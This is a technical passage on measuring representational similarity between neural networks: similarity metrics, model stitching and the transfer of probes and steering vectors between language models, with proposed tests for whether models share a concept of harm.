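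The last two rows matter for comparing value concepts because they cover models that behave differently but otherwise look alike. None of the metrics predicted these differences in behaviour well. A whole-layer score could easily miss a difference in how two models treat unfair requests.

These results are five years old and come from BERT models and small image networks, none of which were trained to refuse requests. Ding and colleagues also didn't test SVCCA itself. Klabunde and colleagues have since published ReSi, a broader benchmark of similarity measures. Gröger and colleagues cite it among several evaluations showing that different metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same models.

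### Telling model families apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used another kind of known answer. They took 35 vision models, all trained on the same image collection, and grouped them by architecture and training method. A metric should give higher similarities within a group than between groups. They measured the separation with

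$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarities. Representational similarity analysis reached 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91. Procrustes alignment had 2.96, an unrestricted linear map 2.09, projection-weighted CCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. Among the metrics that fit a map, separation fell as the map became more flexible.

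This ranking applies only to vision models, and a high $d'$ is not always desirable, because it means the metric responds strongly to architecture and training method. Someone testing whether Llama and Qwen share a concept of fairness may prefer a metric that is insensitive to those differences but still sensitive to fairness. Wu and colleagues suggest that linearly decodable information may be more consistent across model families than geometry is, which would help explain why the CCA-based metrics separate families so poorly. But a metric that gives everything a similar score would also have a low $d'$, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

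Han and colleagues tested whether a metric can identify a network's architecture. They treated one trained vision network as an unknown system and compared it with six candidates, including one with the same architecture, usually with a different seed. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for the layers they tested, but some wrong ones scored almost as high. Linear regression, which predicts each unit of the unknown network from a candidate's activations, sometimes ranked the wrong architecture first. It identified layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, as layers of a recurrent network.

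Both methods also identified architectures better with photographs or realistic objects than with textures and noise. Han and colleagues attribute this to natural image statistics, but the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had about 3,000. With 135 images and 3,000 units, finite-sample bias raises standard CKA for both right and wrong candidates, which would also make them harder to tell apart.

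### A planted test for value concepts

None of these benchmarks includes a value concept, but a researcher can build a test with a known answer for one by copying a model's activations and altering the copy in two controlled ways. A useful score should stay the same after the first alteration and change after the second.

The first change is a random rotation, $\mathbf{R} \mapsto \mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q}$. It preserves everything the model represents, so the score between the original and the copy should stay at its maximum. If the score drops, the code may have an error, or the metric may depend on the choice of coordinates, as metrics that pair individual neurons do.

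The second change scrambles only the concept. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the harm direction, scaled to length one and computed from texts that play no other part in the test. Each activation has a position $c = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ along it. The researcher picks half of the twin pairs at random and exchanges the positions of the two twins:

$$\mathbf{h}_i \mapsto \mathbf{h}_i + (c_j - c_i)\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_j \mapsto \mathbf{h}_j + (c_i - c_j)\,\mathbf{u}$$

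The copy keeps its variance along $\mathbf{u}$ and its values in every perpendicular direction, but position along $\mathbf{u}$ no longer shows which twin is harmful. The researcher should confirm this by training a new probe on the scrambled activations and testing it on held-out pairs. If the probe still does better than guessing, the model also represents harm in other directions, which should be scrambled too.

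Whole-layer scores will mostly fail this test. Scrambling the concept in the ten-coordinate example leaves CKA at 0.999. By contrast, the correlation between the two sets of harm readings should fall from 1 to about 0, and it should fall gradually when the researcher exchanges fewer pairs. If harm is all that separates the readings, exchanging a share $q$ of the pairs gives a correlation of $1-2q$, so exchanging a quarter of them should cut it to 0.5. As a control, the researcher repeats the exchange along a random perpendicular direction with the same variance as harm. A score that falls just as far in this control is not specific to harm.

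Comparing a model with its own copy is the easiest case, so a metric that passes must also be tested on two different models. The researcher can use the same exchange there by scoring Llama against Qwen, scrambling harm in Qwen's activations, and recomputing the score with any map between the models held fixed. If the score only falls from 0.60 to 0.59, almost none of the match came from harm.

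## Testing functional compatibility with model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations, which most of the scores so far can't show because they compare tables of activations. The researcher cuts two models in the middle, joins the first half of one to the second half of the other with a small trainable map, and measures how well the hybrid works. If the models share a usable representation of harm, the hybrid should still treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. But a hybrid can also work well when its two halves have very little in common.

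### Building the hybrid

Call the model that supplies the early layers the source, $A$, and the one that supplies the later layers the receiver, $B$. For a text $x$, let $A_{\le i}(x)$ be the source's activations at layer $i$, $B_{\le j}(x)$ the receiver's activations at layer $j$, and $B_{>j}$ everything the receiver computes after that layer. The hybrid is

$$H(x) = B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big), \qquad T(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h}\mathbf{M} + \mathbf{b}$$

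The researcher freezes both halves and trains only $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, which are the same for every token. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they have about 14.7 million parameters, or 0.2% of the receiver's size. A more powerful map could do some of the models' computation itself. The researcher then compares the hybrid with the uncut receiver.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) traces model stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi, who introduced it for image networks in 2015. It also cites two 2021 studies, one by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak and one by Csiszárik and colleagues, which showed that networks trained on the same task under different settings can be stitched with very little loss of performance. These results suggested that all successful networks learn similar representations, but several later experiments undermine that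 conclusion.

### Four training objectives

The simplest objective is to match the labels $y$ of some task, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the hybrid gives the right answer a high probability:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(H(x),\, y)\big]$$

In a language model, the label can be the next token or the answer to a moral question. The second objective replaces the label with the receiver's own output, so the hybrid has to reproduce the receiver's mistakes too:

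$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(H(x),\, B(x))\big]$$

Direct matching ignores outputs and asks the map to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so the researcher doesn't need to run the receiver's later layers at all:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(A_{\le i}(x)) - B_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2$$

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, add a fourth objective, which also matches the activations in the layers after the cut. If $B_{j\to l}$ stands for the receiver's layers from $j+1$ to $l$, and $k$ is its last layer, they minimise

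$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} c_l\, \frac{\big\|B_{j\to l}(T(A_{\le i}(x))) - B_{\le l}(x)\big\|}{\|B_{\le l}(x)\|}\right]$$

with weights $c_l$ that add up to 1 (for $l=j$, no layers intervene). They argue that the two output objectives can be too forgiving, because a map can exploit quirks in the receiver's decisions. Direct matching can be too strict, since an error in a direction that no later layer uses counts as much as an error in the harm direction.

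### When a layer matches another layer better than itself

In *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, Hernandez and colleagues reported that small image networks could be stitched with high accuracy even between distant layers. To investigate why, Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying only the starting weights within each group. They then repeated the layer-matching test from the previous section and added an easier version within a single network, where the correct match for each layer is itself. The table shows how often each method found the correct layer.

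| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two seeds, ResNet | Two seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on labels | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by the hybrid's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by the misfit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

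With the label-trained map, most transformer layers looked more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Training on labels caused this failure, because every map started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the same test.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the maps were producing activations that never occur in the receiver's normal use. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate the receiver's normal activations from its activations on unrelated images. In most cases the detector could perfectly distinguish the label-trained map's outputs from normal activations, even though the hybrid classified images very well. The map's outputs were unusual inputs that happened to make the receiver's later layers give the right answer. When direct matching gave a high score, the activations it produced looked normal.

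Direct matching also did well on Ding and colleagues' benchmark, described in the previous section, where its rank correlations with differences in probe accuracy were between 0.86 and 0.98 in all twelve comparisons. The correlations for Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had recommended for its consistency, ranged from 0.99 down to not significant. These results all come from image classifiers, though, and in the transformers no method reliably found the corresponding layer in another seed.

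Balogh and Jelasity still consider label training useful for showing that two layers are *not* compatible, because the test is very easy to pass. But two layers may also fail it because training did not find a good map, as Csiszárik and colleagues pointed out.

### Stitching models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds to build models that demonstrably rely on different features. In one dataset, each digit had its own colour, so either colour or shape was enough to identify it. They trained the receiver on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape. They trained one source to name the colour and ignore the digit, and another on plain coloured patches with no digit.

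They then trained the map on the dataset where colour and digit go together. At all five cut points, the hybrids were more accurate than the receiver alone, so by the usual standard a model that detects only colour is fully compatible with one that detects only shape.

The colour model may still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues joined a source trained on plain coloured patches to a receiver trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the map between them on the patches. The source had no shape information to pass on, but accuracy was still 100%, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task. They also replaced the source with random noise, drawing ten random vectors, one per class, and scattering 6,000 points around each. Accuracy was again perfect. Both tests depart from normal practice because they train and test the map on a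 different task from the receiver's. The first experiment followed the usual procedure, with a task that the receiver could already do.

As with a map fitted on the concept vectors themselves, an affine map can send each of the ten cluster centres to any chosen point, including one that the receiver classifies correctly. With only two classes, such as harmful and harmless, it is easier still. Let $p(\mathbf{h})$ be a linear probe in the source, scaled to average 0 on harmless texts and 1 on harmful ones, and let $\mathbf{m}_0$ and $\mathbf{m}_1$ be the receiver's average activations for the two groups. The map

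$$T(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{m}_0 + p(\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{m}_1 - \mathbf{m}_0)$$

sends harmful texts to the receiver's typical harmful activation and discards everything else. If the receiver's later layers respond normally to these averages, the hybrid will classify harm about as well as the probe does. The source could be tracking violent words and the receiver likely consequences, and as long as the two go together in the contrast set, the stitch would look perfect. A stitch trained on moral labels therefore shows little more than a probe would.

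Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, found something similar in small recurrent networks trained to count up to 20 objects. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, whose output varies in only two directions. Grant points out that such a map needs to produce only one adequate activation for each behaviour and can use parts of the source's activations that don't affect the source's behaviour.

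Grant's alternative is to exchange only part of an activation. Each model gets its own rotation, $\mathbf{Q}_A$ or $\mathbf{Q}_B$, which gathers the coordinates that matter for behaviour into one block. (Grant also allows an overall rescaling.) With activations as columns, and $\mathbf{D}$ selecting that block, the receiver continues from

$$\mathbf{h}_B^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{Q}_B^{-1}\big[(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{Q}_B\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{Q}_A\mathbf{h}_A\big]$$

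Training covers swaps between the models in both directions and swaps between two inputs within each model. Grant reports the accuracy in the worst direction. The method is stricter because the transplanted part has to work with the receiver's remaining activity. In the counting networks, the transplanted part needed about four dimensions.

### Checking what the source cannot distinguish

Athanasiadis and colleagues responded to Smith and colleagues by proposing a fix for stitching. If two models rely on different information, they should also ignore different information. For example, a model that relies on colour can't distinguish two digits on the same background, but a model that relies on shape can.

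To use this, they take an image $x$, start from random noise, and adjust the noise until the source's activation at the cut is almost the same as for $x$:

$$\frac{\|A_{\le i}(x') - A_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|A_{\le i}(x)\|} \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. The new image $x'$ may look nothing like $x$ to a person, but to the source's early layers they are nearly identical. The researchers train the map on these substitutes, with the receiver's response to $x'$ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. In effect, the map learns to turn the source's activation for $x$ into the receiver's response to $x'$. That works on ordinary images only if the receiver also treats $x$ and $x'$ alike. Training on labels gains nothing from this procedure, because the label stays the same however the receiver responds to $x'$.

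They stitched four sources into one receiver trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained with a new seed, a model pretrained without labels, and a model trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. This last model had learned to use the pixel and did barely better than guessing on ordinary images. With the usual procedure, it still agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers under all four objectives, including direct matching. With the substitute images, its agreement quickly fell to chance under the three objectives that use the receiver's responses. The drop in agreement grew steadily across the four sources, in the order listed.

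So direct matching alone doesn't prevent false positives, even though it passed Balogh and Jelasity's tests. This is probably because a classifier's late layers group images by class, so matching activations there is close to matching labels. Language models processing general text have no such small set of classes, so direct matching may be safer for them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the map on images with added pixels that revealed the answer, although neither model had been trained on such pixels. Standard stitches relied on these pixels under every objective, but using the substitute images removed most of the effect. A map fitted on moral scenarios could likewise rely on an accidental cue such as sentence length.

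Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check against. Applying their method to language models would take some work, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

### How CKA relates to stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that similar activations put a limit on the stitching error. Let $\mathcal{R}_B$ be the receiver's mean squared error on a task, and $\Delta$ the mean squared misfit that remains after the best linear map. Suppose the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference between two activations by at most a factor of $\kappa$. The hybrid's output then differs from the receiver's by at most $\kappa$ times the misfit, and since root-mean-square errors can at worst add up,

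$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{hybrid}} \le \big(\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_B} + \kappa\sqrt{\Delta}\big)^2$$

With the principal axes from the section on CKA, where $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the texts' positions on the axes of the source and receiver, and $\mu_j$ is the receiver's variance on axis $j$, the misfit is

$$\Delta = \sum_j \mu_j\Big[1 - \sum_i(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2\Big]$$

The same squared overlaps appear in CKA, but CKA weights them by the variances of both models, while $\Delta$ weights them only by the receiver's. A feature can therefore have low variance in the source without increasing the misfit.

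The guarantee runs in one direction. Insulla and colleagues note that similarity in this sense implies successful stitching, but successful stitching doesn't imply similarity, which fits with the coloured digits. The bound also covers only the total damage. In the earlier example with ten coordinates, models that share everything except harm have a $\Delta$ of just 1 out of a total variance of 91, and yet the hybrid loses harm completely. If $\kappa$ is large, as it may be after dozens of layers, the bound allows almost any error. (It also assumes squared error, not the cross-entropy loss used for language models.)

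They also show that if only a linear readout follows the cut, the best hybrid has the same error as the source with its own best linear readout. Stitching just before the output therefore gives no more information than a linear probe of the source, so several of the receiver's layers should follow the cut.

### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of language models from the same family, using general web text. Each pair has two affine maps, $T_\uparrow$ from the smaller model $A$ to the larger model $B$ and $T_\downarrow$ in the opposite direction. The researchers trained them together by direct matching, with an extra penalty if one map did not undo the other. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the two models' activations for a token, the loss is

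$$\|T_\uparrow(\mathbf{a})-\mathbf{b}\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(\mathbf{b})-\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(\mathbf{a}))-\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(\mathbf{b}))-\mathbf{b}\|^2$$

up to averaging over coordinates, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the penalty. They chose a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer in the larger one that had the highest SVCCA score. The table gives the next-token loss, where lower is better.

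| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's later layers | Larger model's early layers, smaller model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe this performance as close to the original and suggest that the weaker model limits the hybrid. That fits the GPT-2 hybrid with a loss of 3.08, but the other five hybrids do worse than both of their source models. The Gemma hybrid with a loss of 3.28 assigns the correct token, on geometric average, only about 40% of the probability that the 9B model does. So an affine map carries over much, but far from all, of what the models compute, even within one family.

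The hybrids have one advantage over the coloured digits as evidence, because a next-token predictor has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens in widely varied contexts, and a map can't succeed at that by sending a few clusters to a few convenient points. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and very few of them depend on whether something is harmful.

The researchers also mapped activations from the smaller model to the larger one and back, which raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of compatibility because the training penalty directly encourages this result and the larger model's later layers never process the activations.

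They then used the maps to move three kinds of tools between models. The first was the sparse autoencoder, which McCann reused across seeds by applying a rotation. Every step except the selection of active features is affine, so the maps can be merged into the autoencoder's weights. If $\mathbf{P}_\uparrow$ and $\mathbf{P}_\downarrow$ are the matrices of the two maps, the encoder becomes $\mathbf{P}_\downarrow\mathbf{W}_e$ and the decoder $\mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{P}_\uparrow$. The transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. But it was a good starting point for further training. For the Pythia pair, reaching about 90% explained variance from there took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation to fit the maps.

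Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70M Pythia model and applied to the 160M Pythia model's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model itself.

The third tool was a steering vector for the language of a reply. For each target language, the researchers took the mean difference between activations on text in that language and on English text. Transferring this vector requires only the matrix, because the constant $\mathbf{b}$ cancels when one mapped activation is subtracted from another. They steered Gemma with its own vector and with one transferred from the other Gemma model, using 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language, and divided the transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector. The ratios clustered around 1, where the transferred vector worked about as well as the model's own, and around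 0, where it hardly worked at all. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Steering for instructions about format gave weaker results.

A similar split appeared among autoencoder features in GPT-2. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or poorly. Value concepts depend on meaning, so an average over Care, Fairness and Loyalty might not describe any of them accurately, and researchers should report each value separately.

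### A stitching test for harmfulness

None of these stitching studies tests a value concept, though other studies may. Grant comes closest, having fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on either toxic or nontoxic text, with three seeds of each. Exchanging parts of activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but it worked no better between two nontoxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. All the copies come from one base model, and Grant measured accuracy over every predicted token. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning changed the models, but it doesn't show whether independently trained models share a concept of toxicity.

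A direct test could use Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Qwen2.5-14B as the receiver, both cut halfway through. The researcher fits the map by direct matching on about a million tokens of neutral text and freezes it, so that it can't learn the harm labels. The researcher then uses new material to test the hybrid separately on next-token loss for ordinary text and on moral classification for 200 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The classification test asks whether each request could cause harm and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

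Three comparisons help interpret the result:

- **An untrained source.** The researcher gives the source random weights and fits a new map in the same way. Insulla and colleagues suggest such a network for measuring how much the map itself learns. It also shows how far the words alone reveal the label.
- **The concept removed.** With the original map still frozen, the researcher deletes the source's harm direction $\mathbf{u}$ (of length one) before the map, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - \big((\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{u}\big)\mathbf{u}$, where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If a new probe can still find harm, more directions have to go.
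- **Something else removed.** Deleting a random direction with the same variance shows how much damage any deletion does.

If $a$ stands for accuracy on the twins, the share of the receiver's ability that survives, beyond what an untrained source provides, is

$$S = \frac{a_{\text{hybrid}} - a_{\text{untrained}}}{a_{\text{receiver}} - a_{\text{untrained}}}$$

The numbers below are invented to show what a convincing result would look like.

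| Model | Next-token loss | Accuracy on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 2.3 | 92% |
| Hybrid | 2.6 | 86% |
| Hybrid with untrained source | 6.5 | 60% |
| Hybrid without the harm direction | 2.6 | 55% |
| Hybrid without a random direction | 2.6 | 86% |

Here $S$ is $26/32$, or 0.81. Stitching preserves the harm concept nearly intact, and deleting the concept does not affect the rest of the language ability. With 400 texts, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between rows would mean little.

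If the loss stayed at 2.6 but accuracy on harm fell to 60%, the models would share much of their general language processing but apparently not a representation of harm. The fitting method could also produce this result, because least squares shrinks whatever it can't predict, which may include harm if the fitting texts rarely vary in it. The researcher should therefore check how well the map predicts the receiver's activations along the receiver's harm direction. If accuracy on harm were high but the loss were 6, the map would be passing on little beyond the label, as in the two-class example.

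The models could still recognise harm by different cues that coincide in the twins. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the earlier one about killing the lights, help separate these cues. A rough substitute for the method of Athanasiadis and colleagues would be to search a large collection of requests for pairs that the source represents almost identically, then check whether the receiver gives both requests in each pair the same harm rating. If the ratings often differ, the two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests differently.

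Stitching Llama to Qwen is harder because their tokenizers split text differently, so many of the source's activations have no counterpart in the receiver. One could fit the map and measure the loss only at positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character. It is simpler to begin with pairs that share a tokenizer, such as the PolyPythias seeds or two sizes of Qwen2.5, although success there is weaker evidence that the concept recurs. Transferring a single safety-related steering vector avoids most of this difficulty, because the receiver keeps processing its own tokens.

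## Transferring probes and steering vectors between models

Stitching transfers all of a model's activations, most of which have nothing to do with values. A researcher can instead transfer a single vector, such as a probe for harm or a mean difference for Care. The receiving model runs on its own tokens and activations as usual, and the researcher tests whether the transferred vector detects the concept there or steers the model towards it.

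The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same neutral texts through both models and fit a map between their activations at one chosen layer in each.
2. Compute the vector in the first model from a contrast set and carry it through the map.
3. For a steering vector, choose how strongly to add it to the second model's activations.
4. Test it on new texts in the second model, alongside that model's own vector for the same concept.

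The calculation in the second step depends on whether the vector is a probe or a steering vector. A bad choice in the third step can make a useful vector look useless, or the reverse.

### Two rules for two kinds of vector

Call the model that supplies the vector the source, $A$, and the other the receiver, $B$. With activations as columns, a forward map $\mathbf{F}$ predicts the receiver's activation from the source's, and a separately fitted reverse map $\mathbf{G}$ does the opposite:

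$$\mathbf{h}_B \approx \mathbf{F}\mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_A \approx \mathbf{G}\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{g}$$

A steering vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is a displacement, which moves the source's activation from $\mathbf{h}_A$ to $\mathbf{h}_A + \boldsymbol{\delta}$. The matching displacement in the receiver is the difference between the mapped endpoints:

$$\big(\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{h}_A+\boldsymbol{\delta})+\mathbf{f}\big) - \big(\mathbf{F}\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{f}\big) = \mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

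So a steering vector goes through the forward map, and the constant $\mathbf{f}$ cancels.

A probe $\mathbf{w}$ turns an activation of the source into a score, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_A$. The receiver has no $\mathbf{h}_A$ to score, but the reverse map estimates one:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_A \approx \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{g}) = (\mathbf{G}^\top\mathbf{w})^\top\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{g}$$

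Transferring a probe therefore means multiplying it by the transpose of the reverse map, which gives $\mathbf{G}^\top\mathbf{w}$. The leftover constant adds the same amount to every score, which keeps the texts in the same order but shifts the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless". A researcher who drops the constant and keeps the old threshold could get poor accuracy from a good probe.

To see why the rules differ, suppose the two models' activations are identical except that the receiver's second coordinate is ten times as large. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 10)$, because the same change is ten times as large along that coordinate in the receiver. The probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0.1)$, which offsets the larger coordinate and keeps the score the same. If the researcher mistakenly applied the forward map to the probe, the score would depend a hundred times as much on the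 second coordinate as it should. With a rotation, this mistake has no effect because $\mathbf{G}^\top = \mathbf{F}$ and the two rules agree.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) call these the steering law and the probe law. They credit both to Chen and colleagues, who moved the decoder and encoder of a sparse autoencoder in the same two ways.

### Setting the strength

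Sadeghi and Becker used the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. At the layers they used, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A steering vector of length 5 would be half as long as LLaMA's activation but would make almost no difference in Gemma. They therefore scale the steering vector to the activation's length, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + a\|\mathbf{h}\|\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ has length one and $a$ is the strength.

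Even this doesn't make the models comparable, because at $a = 0.1$ the side effects in Gemma were about a hundred times larger than at the strength they eventually chose for it. They therefore compare vectors at the same side effect, which they define as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on a set $\mathcal{N}$ of 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

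The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if steering leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the steered probabilities move away from the originals. For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker set a small target value for $K$, equal to what the model's own mean-difference vector produces at a modest strength. They tried every vector at six strengths and estimated its effect at that target value.

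When the steering strength is small, $K$ grows with its square, so they interpolate the effect linearly in $\sqrt{K}$. Suppose a vector has an effect of 0.2 at $K = 0.0004$ and 0.5 at $K = 0.0025$, and the budget for $K$ is 0.0016. The square roots are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, so the budget lies two thirds of the way from the first point to the second, and the estimated effect is 0.4.

This control prevents a vector from scoring better merely because its effect is stronger. But it only covers the next token after neutral sentences, and a vector with a small effect there could still disrupt the answers to moral questions.

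### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with lists of true answers and common falsehoods. For sentiment, they used positive and negative Yelp reviews. They took activations at the last token from a layer about 44% of the way through each model. They fitted the maps on 12,800 unlabelled whole and half sentences from Wikipedia, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

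Steering was measured by how it changed the receiving model's output probabilities. For truthfulness, the measure was the gap in log-probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model continued a review from "Overall, the experience was", and the measure compared the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words.

Before moving anything, they checked which direction works best inside each model, using a family of directions

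$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_W + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Delta\mu}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\Delta\mu}$ is the mean difference and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference itself. A smaller one discounts directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot, which makes for a better probe. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98 and the mean differences only 0.60 to 0.89.

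Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. For truthfulness, steering with a direction near the best probe had 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference, at the same level of side effects. In a sweep of ten layers per model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference, but when the texts used for probing and steering matched, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

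So in the transfer test they carried a probe and a mean difference separately, each by its own rule. They compared each with the receiver's own version:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{carried}}-\frac12}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\frac12}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\text{effect of carried vector}}{\text{effect of own vector}}$$

| Source and receiver | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
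|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance, while transferred mean-difference steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The percentage was lower for steering than for probes in 11 of 12 cases.

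Part of that gap comes from the scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, so near the top a large loss of separation lowers it by only a few points. Suppose the receiver's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe 0.90. The ratio of their margins above 0.5 is $0.40/0.47$, or 0.85. Each AUROC can also be converted to $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The carried probe then has a $d'$ of 1.81 and the receiver's own probe 2.66, a ratio of about 0.68. On this scale Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation, and steering did worse in 9 of 12 cases.

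Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a ratio of at least 0.8 strong sharing and one below 0.5 weak sharing. By that standard, nine of the twelve cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio falls between the two thresholds. Truthfulness counts as shared from LLaMA to Gemma, but only for probing. Sentiment counts as shared for both probing and steering from LLaMA to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker therefore say only that probes tend to transfer more reliably than steering vectors. The "11 of 12" result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it rests on three models and an oddity in one of them affects eight of the twelve cases.

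The maps are the other weak point. They predicted 48 to 70% of the variance in the receiver's activations on new neutral text, but only 23 to 47% on the sentiment texts and 13 to 26% on the truthfulness texts. Some of the loss in steering effect may therefore come from the maps rather than from disagreement between the models.

Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the rules deliberately. Probes sent into Gemma through the forward map kept between −10% and 17% of its above-chance performance, compared with 86 to 91% with the probe rule. Steering vectors did worse under the probe rule in all twelve cases, and those from Gemma had almost no effect. Researchers who use one rule for both could easily mistake the resulting error for a difference between models. An orthogonal Procrustes map, for which the two rules are the same, matched the probe rule in ten of the twelve cases, but Sadeghi and Becker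 didn't test it for steering.

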